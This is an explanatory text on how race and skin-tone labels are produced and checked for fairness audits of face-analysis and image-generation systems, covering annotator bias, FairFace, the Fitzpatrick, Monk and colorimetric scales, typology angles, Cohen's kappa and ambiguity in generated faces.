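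That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The difference in Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.02 and 0.07. LAOFIW's three classifiers agreed with one another less than the mixed set did. Classifiers trained on parts of one dataset also learn from images with the same sources and photographic style, which could make them agree more even if the annotators of every dataset had followed the same rules.

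The pattern of disagreement is more informative. The four classifiers agreed most about people labelled Black (an average kappa of 0.78) and Asian (0.73), and less about those labelled South Asian (0.65) and white (0.62). Khan and Fu then collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, choosing two from each region that were far apart:

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
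| Europe | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| South Asia | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |

Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the values are uncertain, but some of the gaps are very large. Khan and Fu attribute them to the narrow range of Black and Asian faces in the datasets. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so a classifier trained on a dataset whose Black faces come largely from the United States learns little about how to classify Ethiopians.

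High agreement on the label "Black" across datasets may mean only that the datasets contain similar faces. An auditor could find that a system works equally well for Black and white people without having tested it on anyone from East Africa. Some researchers label skin tone instead of race partly to avoid these broad categories.

### How FairFace got its labels

Many later audits depend on FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo built it from photographs taken mainly from a large Flickr collection, and had three crowd workers assign each face to one of seven groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. If at least two workers agreed, their answer became the label, without any input from the people in the photographs.

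A majority vote usually corrects one worker's careless mistake, but it can't correct a mistake that most workers make. Suppose that each of three workers recognises an Indian face 80% of the time, like the Indian raters in Lakshmi and colleagues' study, and that their errors are independent. At least two of them will then be right about 90% of the time. If each worker is right only 45% of the time, like the American raters, the majority will be right about 43% of the time, slightly less often than a single worker.

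Later auditors use FairFace mostly because it's convenient. Its racial groups are reasonably balanced, and it comes with a trained classifier that will sort any new collection of faces into the same seven groups in a few hours. But an auditor who runs the classifier also adopts the crowd workers' judgements and the categories they had to choose from. There is no multiracial or Native American category, so the classifier assigns people in those groups to other categories, and a composition audit will report that they make up 0% of any dataset.

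Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a model to estimate age from FairFace images, with equally large racial groups and the same mix of ages in each. The model still performed worst on the faces they call "black-annotated". The phrase is clumsy, but it makes clear that the label came from annotators, and more auditors could adopt it.

FairFace's age labels also record annotators' impressions, so the gap could partly reflect less consistent guesses about Black faces.

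### *Parda* and the limits of self-declaration

Self-declared labels avoid this guesswork but have their own problems, several of which appear in UFPR-PEs, the benchmark built from videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians. The politicians declared their race or colour using the five categories of the Brazilian census: white, black, *parda*, yellow (mostly people of East Asian descent) and indigenous. In 2022, 45.3% of Brazil's population was *parda*, the largest category, while 43.5% was white and 10.2% black.

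Diano and colleagues leave *parda* in Portuguese because the term is based on appearance and social perception, whereas "mixed-race" would imply something about a person's ancestors. A politician who declares herself *parda* is therefore partly reporting how she looks to other Brazilians. This makes self-report and perception harder to separate than in the American studies, although the politician still decides what to declare.

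The label has no good equivalent among FairFace's seven groups. "Latino", the obvious choice, would erase the distinction that the Brazilian categories make, because it could describe a white Brazilian and a Black Brazilian equally well. Translating in the other direction doesn't work either because, as Khan and Fu note, someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil.

Declarations may also respond to incentives such as electoral quotas. Suppose there are 300 *parda* politicians, and a face recogniser fails on 20% of their pictures and 10% of pictures of white politicians. If 100 more politicians declare themselves *parda* instead of white, the *parda* failure rate drops to 17.5% and the gap shrinks by a quarter, with no change to the software. It would be hard to call those 100 declarations false, though, because the category has no test of descent.

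In the benchmark, the recogniser identified nearly everyone correctly in clear pictures. In the most difficult pictures, it did best on white politicians, somewhat worse on black and *parda* politicians, whose results were very similar, and worst on yellow and indigenous politicians. But when the gallery of known faces lacked some of the people to be identified, indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy. A group's rank can evidently depend on the task, even when the labels stay the same.

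Diano and colleagues tested only one recogniser and defined a difficult picture as one with a low similarity score. Comparing groups within that set can't show whether some groups' pictures are in it more often, and that difference may account for much of the unfairness.

### What official testers use

Government testers often have better information than a photograph, but they use different kinds. In the UK National Physical Laboratory's test of police software, subjects defined their own ethnicity, so the false match rates for each group don't depend on how an annotator judged their faces.

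The results depend on the racial categories used. In Britain, "Asian" usually refers to people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, whereas Lakshmi and colleagues report that the Asian Americans in the Chicago Face Database mostly have East Asian ancestry. The result for Asian subjects is weak evidence about how the software would treat Chinese or Korean faces. There were only 401 subjects in total, so splitting the Asian group would leave very few people in each subgroup.

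NIST works with existing government photographs of millions of people and can't ask them how they identify. In its test of age estimators, it groups people by place of birth, which allowed it to report separate results for 17-year-olds born in East Africa. Place of birth comes from records, not from someone looking at a face, so errors in the label are unlikely to correlate with errors in the software.

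Country of birth works better as a substitute for ethnicity for some countries than for others. Nearly everyone born in South Korea has Korean ancestry, but being born in Brazil doesn't reveal whether a person is white, black or *parda*. If software fails mainly on one of those groups, the Brazilian average will hide much of the problem. A woman of Indian descent born in Kenya counts as East African, and her daughter born in Chicago counts as American. Country of birth also can't be used to compare Black and white Americans, the comparison many people in the United States most want to see.

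Police records would allow that comparison, since US mugshots come with race labels, but NIST leaves the labels out of its age test because it considers them unreliable. Research that Porter and colleagues review suggests that such labels go wrong partly because people who fill in a form about somebody else use the surroundings as well as the face. American Indians are more likely to appear as American Indian on their death certificates if they die on a reservation or near other American Indians, and interviewers classify people in inner cities as Black more often than people elsewhere who identify the same way. If police officers also do this, two men who look alike and identify the same way could end up in different groups because they were arrested in different parts of town.

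## Skin tone as physical colour and as social perception

One attraction of labelling skin tone instead of race is that the colour of a man's skin doesn't depend on where he is arrested, while a police officer's impression of his race may. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose skin tone in *Gender Shades* for a technical reason. Default camera settings favour lighter skin, so photographs of people with darker skin can be badly exposed, and face analysis software can perform poorly on such pictures.

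"Skin tone" can mean the physical colour of a person's skin or how light or dark the person looks to others, which is a perceived attribute. The most important part of physical skin colour is lightness, written L*, which a colorimeter measures on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Most people's skin falls between about 30 and 70.

### Three scales for human raters

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose ultraviolet doses for treating skin disease. The original four types were all meant for white patients, and he added two for darker skin in 1988. A doctor assigns the type by asking how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. Type I always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale is skewed, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white.

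The sociologist Ellis Monk worked with Google on a replacement for the Fitzpatrick scale, the ten-point Monk scale, which the company released in 2022. An annotator compares the person with ten colours, shown as flat swatches or shaded spheres, and picks the closest. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, a survey of 2,214 people in the United States, respondents considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the Monk scale or the 40 shades of Rihanna's Fenty make-up range.

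Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) introduced a third scale in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*. They objected that nobody had published the method behind Monk's ten colours, and found that the lighter ones didn't match real skin very well. Their Colorimetric scale has ten colours, evenly spaced in lightness from 20 to 70, which they derived from colorimeter readings of 2,517 faces.

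The study compared 1,747 people's ratings of their own skin on all three scales with colorimeter readings from the backs of their hands. The last column of the table shows how much measured lightness had to change, on average, to move a rating by one step.

| Scale | Steps | Basis | Lightness units per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | Reaction to sunlight | 14.7 |
| Monk | 10 | Range of skin tones in society | 7.4 |
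| Colorimetric | 10 | Colorimeter readings | 4.9 |

The Colorimetric scale was the most sensitive to lightness, as expected, since the team that ran the test had built it from colorimeter readings. But people's answers also depended on the background. When the swatches appeared on white instead of grey, people chose colours 1.1 steps lighter on the Colorimetric scale and 0.7 steps lighter on the Monk scale. A bright background makes a swatch look darker, so people need a lighter one to match their skin.

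### Lightness, hue and the typology angle

A colorimeter shines its own light on a small patch of skin, which removes the effect of the room's lighting. Besides lightness, it reports a*, which runs from green to red, and b*, which runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle combines lightness with b*:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher individual typology angle means lighter skin. If L* is 65 and b* is 18, the angle is about 40°. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) report that researchers use 28° as a boundary between Fitzpatrick's three lighter and three darker types, but warn that the angle correlates poorly with experts' labels.

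Many auditors calculate the angle from the pixels of a photograph, so lighting affects the result. Suppose a dim photograph shows the same person with an L* of 55 and an unchanged b*. The angle falls to about 16°, and the person moves from the lighter group to the darker one.

The formula also leaves out a*. Two people with the same lightness and a b* of 18 have the same typology angle even if one has an a* of 8 and the other, whose skin is much redder, has an a* of 16. Thong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting lightness together with a hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), which is 66° for the first person and 48° for the second. They classify skin with a hue angle above 55° as yellowish and below 55° as reddish. In two widely used face datasets, CelebAMask-HQ and FFHQ, only about 6% and 5% of the images showed skin that was both dark and yellowish, a shortage that measuring lightness alone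 would not have revealed.

Devices that measure skin colour can also produce different results. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device's repeated readings were nearly identical, and lightness values from the two devices had a correlation of 0.98. Yet typology angles from one device were on average 36° lower than those from the other. One participant who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type received an angle of −32°, which corresponds to the darkest type.

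A correlation of 0.98 means the devices ranked people in almost the same order, which can happen even if one device gives everyone a darker reading. An auditor can therefore compare people measured with the same device, but should be careful about combining readings from different ones. No agreed standard exists for deciding which device was right.

### How much photographs change skin lightness

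*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a photograph can replace a colorimeter. The team took colorimeter readings from both cheekbones of 345 volunteers at a biometrics laboratory in Maryland, 181 of whom identified as Black and 164 as White. It also had photographs of the same people from many cameras, some taken that day and others over the previous five years. Software located the skin in each photograph and averaged its colour.

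The lightness of one person's skin varied by about 38 units between the lightest and darkest photographs, while the average Black and White subjects differed by only 13 units. Howard and colleagues say in one place that the 13-unit gap comes from the photographs and in another that it comes from colorimeter readings, but the variation within a person is about three times as large either way.

That comparison somewhat overstates how unreliable photographs are, because the gap between the lightest and darkest picture grows with the number of pictures, and there were about 18 of each person. If the values were normally distributed, a range of 38 units would imply a standard deviation of roughly 10. A measurement from a single photograph would still often be wrong by nearly as much as the difference between the two groups.

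Better control over the photography made a large difference:

| Source of the lightness value | Correlation with the colorimeter |
|---|---|
| Different cameras, different days | 0.45 |
| Different cameras, same day, adjusted for each camera's average | 0.78 |
| One camera, same day, corrected with a grey background | 0.92 |

The last correction works because the background is the same grey in every picture. If it looks too bright, the picture is overexposed, and the software can subtract the excess from the face.

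So an auditor who controls the camera can measure skin lightness quite well without a colorimeter. Someone who downloads photographs from the web can't make these corrections, because the cameras are unknown and there is no standard background. For web images, the correlation may be even lower than 0.45, since Howard and colleagues took all their photographs in one laboratory under ordinary office lighting, while web images also include photographs taken at sunset, in nightclubs and with flash.

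### Fitzpatrick type against race

Howard and colleagues also asked each subject to choose the Fitzpatrick description that best fitted their skin. Race alone accounted for 72% of the variation in measured skin lightness, Fitzpatrick type alone for 48%, and both together for 77%. Black subjects most often chose type VI and White subjects type III, which explains most of the relationship between Fitzpatrick type and lightness. Among people of the same race, the rank correlation between type and lightness was only 0.23.

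The sample favoured race as a predictor of skin lightness, because it contained only two groups and their skin colours overlapped very little. Race would probably predict lightness less well in a sample that also had Latino and South Asian people. The Fitzpatrick scale would still be a poor predictor, though, because it did badly within each group.

Howard and colleagues advise against any use of the Fitzpatrick scale to evaluate computer vision, and add that labels assigned from photographs aren't Fitzpatrick types, because nobody has asked the people pictured how their skin reacts to the sun. This applies to *Gender Shades*, but it barely weakens the paper's main finding. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into two broad groups and took most of their portraits from countries with very different skin colours, so few people are likely to have ended up in the wrong group.

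### When bad measurements make race look like the cause

Suppose a face recogniser does worse on darker skin and race makes no difference beyond that. An auditor with poor measurements of skin tone could easily conclude that race was the cause. Howard and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation. They gave each of their 345 subjects an invented similarity score, which stands for how confidently a recogniser matches two pictures of the same person:

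score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

The formula used standardised values for age and lightness, with lightness measured by the colorimeter, and did not include race. The team then analysed the scores as if it didn't know how they were produced. It drew 1,000 random samples of the subjects and, for each sample, used a standard statistical procedure to choose which of gender, age, lightness and race to include in the model.

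| Lightness values in the analysis | Models that included lightness | Models that included race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from different cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

The 16.5% is expected because the procedure used the Akaike information criterion, which includes a single irrelevant variable about 16% of the time.

The 99.6% arises because race is correlated with true lightness. A noisy photograph loses much of the information about how light a person's skin is, and race supplies some of it, so the procedure keeps race and often drops lightness. Even in the models that kept lightness, its estimated effect averaged 0.003, below the true value of 0.01.

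Howard and colleagues built the assumption that skin lightness causes recognisers to fail into their simulated scores, so the simulation doesn't show that this happens in real recognisers. But it does cast doubt on studies that seem to have ruled out skin tone as a cause. In one study they cite, a recogniser produced more false matches for African Americans than for white people, and skin tone estimated from the photographs didn't explain the difference. Skin tone may have had nothing to do with it, but poor estimates could have produced the same result.

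### How race changes the skin tone people see

Unlike software that averages pixels, human annotators can notice when a picture is too dark and allow for it. Cook and colleagues, including all four researchers from the 2021 study, tested how well people do this. They showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. Four identified as Black and four as White, and each group included both lighter and darker people. There were three photographs of each person, from three cameras, and each rater saw one of them. Half the raters used the Monk scale and half used the Colorimetric scale.

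The raters corrected for much of the difference between cameras. The same faces were about 23 lightness units darker in one camera's pictures than in another's, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only five or six units.

Raters did much worse at ignoring a subject's race. At equal measured lightness, they rated White-identified subjects about two steps lighter than Black-identified ones. This gap equals 13 units of lightness on the Colorimetric scale and 18 on the Monk scale, or between a third and nearly half of the range of human skin. On the Colorimetric scale, the average rating was below 4 for every picture of a White subject and above 4 for every picture of a Black subject. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all showed the effect. A rater's own race mattered far less, with a difference of two to three units between Black and White raters.

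The experiment's weakness is that it had only eight subjects. About 250 people rated each picture on each scale, so Cook and colleagues know very precisely how people see these eight faces, but adding raters wouldn't show how typical the faces are. Their statistical model describes each subject by lightness, hue, colour intensity, gender and race, which leaves little room for eight people to differ in any other way. The margins of error are therefore too narrow, and the estimate of 13 to 18 units could change a good deal with other faces. Lip colour could be one reason, since redder lips make skin look lighter and darker lips make it look darker.

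Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. In *The "face race lightness illusion"*, Laeng, Kiambarua and colleagues (2018) showed people online an African face and a European face matched for average brightness and contrast. Most respondents, whatever their own ethnicity, thought the African face had darker skin.

### Agreement on the Monk scale

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, reach a more encouraging conclusion about annotators. The study is from Google, and Monk is a co-author. The team photographed 19 people, whose skin tones covered the whole Monk scale, in good and bad lighting. Monk approved the label treated as correct for each person.

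Five photographers in India and five in the United States then labelled a well-lit and a badly lit picture of nearly all the subjects. The Indian group's median label was within one step of Monk's for 89% of the pictures, and the American group's was for 83%. The Indian photographers saw one subject as lighter than the American ones did, mostly choosing steps 3 to 5 instead of 5 to 7. But the two groups differed significantly on only three pictures, and chance could have produced a couple of those differences, given the dozens of comparisons.

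A larger test used trained crowd workers in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines, with five from each country labelling every picture. The median of all their labels was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. The average distance from Monk's label was 0.78 steps in both good and bad lighting, so these annotators also seem to have allowed for exposure. This time the regional differences were clearly larger than chance would produce, and they appeared again when the workers labelled about 87,000 faces in ordinary photographs from Open Images.

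Schumann and colleagues advise auditors to collect ten ratings per picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. One rating per region is probably enough if the pictures are well lit. They also recommend training annotators on examples from the whole scale and considering local annotators when a system is meant for one region.

An error of one step is not trivial. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, one step on the Monk scale corresponded to 8.5 units of lightness, so two labels that are each within one step of Monk's label could be 17 units apart. Counting labels within one step as agreement will also raise the agreement rate in nearly any study of skin tone labels. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators label 1,000 people on the Monk scale. They chose exactly the same step only 39% of the time, but were within one step of each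 other 88% of the time.

Agreement also depends on who is in the pictures. Matias and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 means perfect consistency. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated rather than between raters. Their 1,000 people included 100 from each of the ten steps, so the differences between people were very large. Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, obtained only about 0.65 with three annotators and 90 hospital patients, whose skin tones were less evenly spread. The annotators also saw only a cheek or a forehead.

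Cu and colleagues also found that annotators placed patients nearer the middle of the scale than the patients had placed themselves. Some of this difference would occur with any two imperfect ratings, because an annotator who disagrees with a patient's rating at the end of the scale can only choose one nearer the middle. The patients also rated themselves without a mirror and may have been thinking of their arms.

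### How the labelling task changes the labels

The design of a labelling task can affect skin tone labels even when the pictures and annotators stay the same. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to label six pictures each. Some saw portraits, and others saw medical photographs of skin conditions without a whole face. They used either Fitzpatrick or Monk swatches, arranged from light to dark or from dark to light. Each annotator marked the lightest and darkest tones that seemed plausible rather than a single tone, which let the researchers measure each person's uncertainty as well as disagreement between people.

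Annotators agreed more about the portraits than about the medical pictures. Barrett and colleagues suspect that a face also lets annotators use race as a clue to skin tone. If Cook and colleagues are right about the effect of race, a visible face could increase agreement while making the answers less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the medical pictures came from a different dataset and some annotators found them disturbing.

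Annotators were generally more certain, marking narrower ranges, when the scale ran from dark to light, except with Fitzpatrick swatches with medical pictures. The choice of scale had no significant effect on agreement. The annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their marks or their certainty, but 78% of them were White, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

Some researchers have made the confusion of skin tone with race worse by naming skin tone categories after races or regions. Barrett and colleagues found this in four of the 50 papers they reviewed. One paper included "Asian-skin" as a skin tone, and another used "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks".

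### Why annotators can be both consistent and biased

Schumann and colleagues conclude that people can label skin tone reliably, while Cook and colleagues conclude that these labels are strongly biased. The findings are compatible because annotators can agree with one another and share the same bias. Suppose a Black man and a White man both have a measured lightness of 50, and three annotators all give the White man a 4 on the Monk scale and the Black man a 6. The annotators agree perfectly, and they may be describing exactly how most people would see the two men. But the labels are wrong as measurements of skin colour, because the two men's skin is equally light.

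A bias that all annotators share can even raise the usual measures of agreement. In the example, it creates a difference between the two men's ratings that all the annotators agree on, which raises the intraclass correlation. The ratings in Cook and colleagues' experiment had intraclass correlations between 0.81 and 0.92, despite the large effect of race.

Schumann and colleagues checked the accuracy of labels against the judgement of the scale's creator, whereas Cook and colleagues checked it against instrument readings. Schumann's team wanted labels that matched social perception. It recruited photographers as its experts because dermatologists in a pilot had tried to work out the colour of skin hidden under clothing.

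The main disagreement is about what a larger and more varied group of annotators can achieve. Ten ratings from five regions will average out individual mistakes and some regional habits, but not a bias that people in every region share. Cook and colleagues still found a strong effect of race with 250 varied raters per picture. Training might help. Schumann's annotators had practised on people of different ethnicities, which Cook's had not, but nobody can tell from the Google study whether this helped because the team didn't measure its subjects' skin.

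### Camera faults and colourism

If an auditor suspects that a camera or sensor works badly on darker skin, they should measure the skin's physical colour with a colorimeter or with carefully controlled photographs from a separate camera. The camera being audited responds to the light that the skin reflects, whatever race people think the person is.

Estimating skin tone from the same pictures used to test a system can create a false difference in failure rates between groups. Suppose 500 people with lighter skin and 500 with darker skin try to unlock a phone with their faces. The camera underexposes 10% of the pictures in each group, and the software fails only on half of those. The true failure rate is 5% in both groups. If a program estimates skin tone from these pictures and labels everyone in an underexposed picture as having darker skin, the darker group grows to 550 people and contains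 all 50 failures. The measured failure rate is then about 9% for darker skin and zero for lighter skin.

Pixel colour is still useful as a separate measurement. Thong and colleagues prefer it for testing software because it is the only skin colour the software receives. An auditor who has both pixel colours and colorimeter readings can distinguish two faults that need different repairs: a camera that darkens some people's faces too much, and software that fails even on well-exposed pictures of dark skin.

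Colourism is discrimination against people with darker skin, often among members of the same ethnic group. Perceived skin tone is the better measure for studying it, because people discriminate according to what they see. Schumann and colleagues cite research that links perceived skin tone to wages, education, job applications and health. Psychologists sometimes choose subjective ratings for the same reason. *Skin and Bones*, a study of what makes a face look typical of its race, used ratings instead of an instrument because its purpose was to explain perceived differences. Generated faces have only a perceived tone, because they have no physical skin to measure.

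Suppose an auditor wants to know whether software that ranks applicants for modelling jobs favours lighter skin. Comparing everyone rated light with everyone rated dark will mix colourism with racism, because the ratings partly reflect perceived race. Comparing lighter-looking and darker-looking Black applicants would come closer to isolating colourism. The annotators should probably come from the country where the software will be used, since people in India and the United States may disagree about who looks dark.

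## Ambiguous faces and disagreeing annotators

Two people can look carefully at the same portrait and choose different labels, as the Indian and American photographers sometimes did with the Monk scale. A face is ambiguous if competent viewers don't agree on its label. An auditor who needs a single number often takes a majority vote or leaves out the ambiguous faces, and either choice can change the result.

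### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from careless mistakes. Somebody who has labelled 400 portraits in an afternoon may click "male" for an obvious woman, and would correct the answer on a second look. In other cases the picture doesn't contain enough information. The face may be in deep shadow, or have features that viewers associate with several ethnic groups. Annotators can also apply different standards. One annotator may label a woman with one Black and one white parent as Black because she has visible African ancestry, while another labels her multiracial.

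It can be hard to tell which of these caused a disagreement. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) had two coders describe 100 videos from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. One coder noted a downward gaze in 93 videos and the other in 79, and they also differed over beds, windows and rain. Their instructions were to record too much rather than too little, so the second coder may have been careless. Flathers and colleagues think this coder concentrated on more distinctive objects, which would be a difference in standards.

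A majority vote usually corrects careless slips, but it also hides disagreement about ambiguous faces. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain face female. A panel of three will label it female about 65% of the time, a panel of nine 73% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label more repeatable without making the face any less ambiguous. If the dataset contains only the winning labels, nobody can distinguish this face from one that everybody would call female.

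When annotators have different standards, a vote mostly reflects which standard was more common among the people hired. If 70% of annotators would call the woman with one Black parent Black and 30% would call her multiracial, a large panel will almost always label her Black. With the opposite split, the label will almost always be multiracial, even though every annotator was careful and consistent in both cases.

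### Who the annotators are

An auditor who keeps every individual answer can partly separate these causes of disagreement. Accidental errors are scattered over faces that other annotators find easy. Ambiguity causes disagreement over particular faces, among annotators of every background. When annotators apply different standards, each gives the same answer on seeing a face again, but answers may differ between annotators by country, age or training.

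In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton and colleagues (2024) tested whether such divisions exist by asking people to label pictures of faces of different ethnicities and sexes. The labellers' stereotypes and demographics both influenced their labels. Careful instructions may therefore not be enough to produce a common standard, because two people can read the same definition and associate different faces with it.

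Other researchers can look for this effect only if they know the annotators' attributes. PHASE, a dataset of perceived attributes for people in web photographs, publishes these along with the labels. An auditor can then check whether, for example, older annotators give systematically different age labels from younger ones. The comparison is fair only if the two groups saw similar pictures, so assigning pictures at random helps. The comparison can also miss differences in standards caused by something unrelated to the recorded attributes, such as whether an annotator grew up among people like those in the pictures.

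### How kappa corrects for chance

Annotators will sometimes agree by luck, particularly when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. To calculate it, one multiplies the share of faces the first annotator gave a label by the share the second gave the same label, then adds the products for all labels. A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed only as often as expected by chance.

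Flathers and colleagues generated their videos from the one-word prompt "Depression", half in the Sora app and half through OpenAI's API. The two coders then labelled the figures in the videos. The chance agreement in the table is calculated from the published agreement and kappa.

| Attribute | Agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement | Kept in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 1.00 | – | Yes |
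| Age | 89% | 0.38 | 82% | Yes |
| Race or ethnicity | 68% | 0.53 | 32% | No |
| Apparent social class | 56% | 0.20 | 45% | No |

The coders agreed on age much more often than on race, but kappa is lower for age because it measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved. For age, their agreement exceeded chance by 7 of a possible 18 percentage points, or 38% (calculated before rounding). For race, it exceeded chance by 36 of a possible 68 points, or 53%.

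Chance agreement on age is so high because 88% of the figures received the label 20–30. If that was the first coder's share, the second must have chosen 20–30 for somewhat more than 90% of figures to produce a kappa as low as 0.38. With 100 figures, and all other ages treated as one group, the answers might have looked like this:

| | Second coder: 20–30 | Second coder: another age |
|---|---|---|
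| First coder: 20–30 | 85 | 3 |
| First coder: another age | 8 | 4 |

These numbers give 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.36, close to the published value. At least one coder chose an age other than young adult for 15 figures, but both did so for only four. The labels are good evidence that most of the figures look like young adults, which is how Flathers and colleagues used them, but they would be poor evidence about whether the app shows older people more often than the developer version does.

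A low kappa can result from a rare label as well as from inaccurate annotators. Suppose two annotators each identify gender correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of faces. If half the faces are women's, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are women's, agreement is still 82%, but kappa falls to 0.25. Comparing kappas between datasets, or between attributes in one dataset, can therefore be misleading unless the auditor also reports how common each label was.

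Dropping race is harder to defend than keeping age. Flathers and colleagues suspect that the coders disagreed because many of the figures looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous. If so, the disagreement is a finding about Sora 2, and leaving race out hides it. They could have published each coder's counts separately. If both coders had labelled most figures white, for example, readers could have relied on that conclusion even though the coders disagreed about individual figures.

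### Generated faces have no hidden answer

If annotators disagree about a real woman's ethnicity, asking her settles how she identifies, though her answer may not explain how she looks to others. A figure in a Sora video has no self-identified race or gender, and the prompt "Depression" didn't request either, so only perceived and inferred labels are available.

For a real person, an "unclear" label usually means that the annotator lacks information that exists somewhere, but for a generated face it may be a complete and accurate description. If 60% of viewers see a generated face as female and 40% as male, hiring more viewers will give a more precise estimate of that split, but it won't reveal the face's real gender.

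Attempts to make generators fairer can create more ambiguous faces. The method in *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) picks a target gender or race at random for each picture and adjusts the generator's internal signals to produce it. A simpler version added the target's signal without removing the existing one, and sometimes produced people with mixed or ambiguous attributes. EquiSteer removes the existing signal first to make this less likely. An auditor comparing a generator before and after such an adjustment should check whether the number of ambiguous faces has changed, since a change in ambiguity can look like a change in demographic balance.

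### Does the prompt supply the truth?

One objection is that the prompt provides a ground truth for generated faces. On this view, if the auditor asked for a Black woman, the picture shows a Black woman, and no annotator's bias can affect the label.

The requested gender is the right label when an audit examines how generators respond to requests. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked four generators for a man and a woman in each of 20 occupations, starting each pair from the same random noise. The men were more often doing the job, while the women were more often idle or posing for the camera. Because the audit compares the results of asking for a man and asking for a woman, it should group the images by requested gender. This also avoids circularity. If a classifier labeled people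 as men partly because of a confident pose or a tool, sorting the images by inferred gender could exaggerate the difference in how generators depict men and women.

The requested label works less well when the question is about appearance. Suppose a forensic team is testing whether a program that detects AI-generated portraits misses more fakes that look Asian. The program misses 20% of fakes that look Asian and 5% of those that look white. If the team sorts its portraits by prompt, and one in five of those requested as Asian looks white, it will measure a miss rate of 17% for the Asian group and a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 15.

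Generators sometimes fail to follow prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues note that a request for a man without eyeglasses can produce a man wearing them. Chakraborty and colleagues used a model to check the gender shown in generated images. By that check, three of the generators showed the requested gender in every ordinary image, while the oldest did so in 97.4%.

Composition audits have a more basic problem. They usually test what a generator does when the prompt doesn't specify gender or race, as in "a photo of a doctor", so the auditor has to get those labels from the picture.

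### What "known" meant in the test of three classifiers

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports an October 2026 test of FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace that took its "known" labels from the image prompts. Nobody checked independently whether the faces looked as requested. CLIP's race labels matched the prompts for 95.3% of faces, about as often as FairFace's, while DeepFace's matched for 87.7%.

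Another experiment in the same paper shows why it is risky to assume that a generated picture matches the instructions given to the generator. The paper's steering method assigned a race and gender to each person in a group without changing the prompt. At the chosen settings, FairFace's label matched the assigned race for only 71% of people and the assigned gender for 76%. Treating the assignments as ground truth would give FairFace a 29% error rate for race, but many of those mismatches are probably steering failures. Pictures may also fail to match the race or gender specified in a prompt.

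A high match rate is still informative if the generator and the classifier make errors independently, because they would then be unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their errors may not be independent, because both generators in the test use versions of CLIP to interpret prompts, and CLIP was also one of the three classifiers. If CLIP associates "Indian woman" with a narrow range of faces, the generator may draw that kind of face and the classifier may recognise it. The two could then match even if neither works well for Indian women in general.

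Requested faces may also be easier to classify than the faces in an ordinary audit, because naming a race in the prompt makes the generator more likely to show it visibly. Faces generated from a prompt like "a doctor" may be less typical of any group. The test also kept only pictures in which a detector found the requested number of faces, which probably removed some of the harder faces.

### What happened to Latino and Middle Eastern faces

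The test of the three classifiers used four racial categories: white, Black, Asian and Indian. It left out Latino and Middle Eastern because earlier research had found that classifiers often confused them with other groups. No prompt specified a person from either group. When FairFace or DeepFace gave one of the unused labels, the test counted it as an abstention.

FairFace abstained on race for 2.5% of the 1,832 faces (about 46), and DeepFace for 7.5% (about 137). It isn't clear whether these faces count as errors in the published accuracy figures. If the figures exclude them, FairFace matched the prompt for about 93% of all the faces, and DeepFace for about 81%. CLIP never abstained, because it could choose only from the four categories.

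Leaving out the two groups could have a much larger effect than these percentages suggest. A classifier can't confuse Latino faces with white ones in a test that has no Latino faces, and CLIP can't mislabel a white face as Latino if Latino isn't an option. The test therefore leaves out some of the errors most likely to occur when an auditor uses a classifier on unrestricted output. With only these four categories, CLIP would miss everyone who looks Latino, just as FairFace misses multiracial people.

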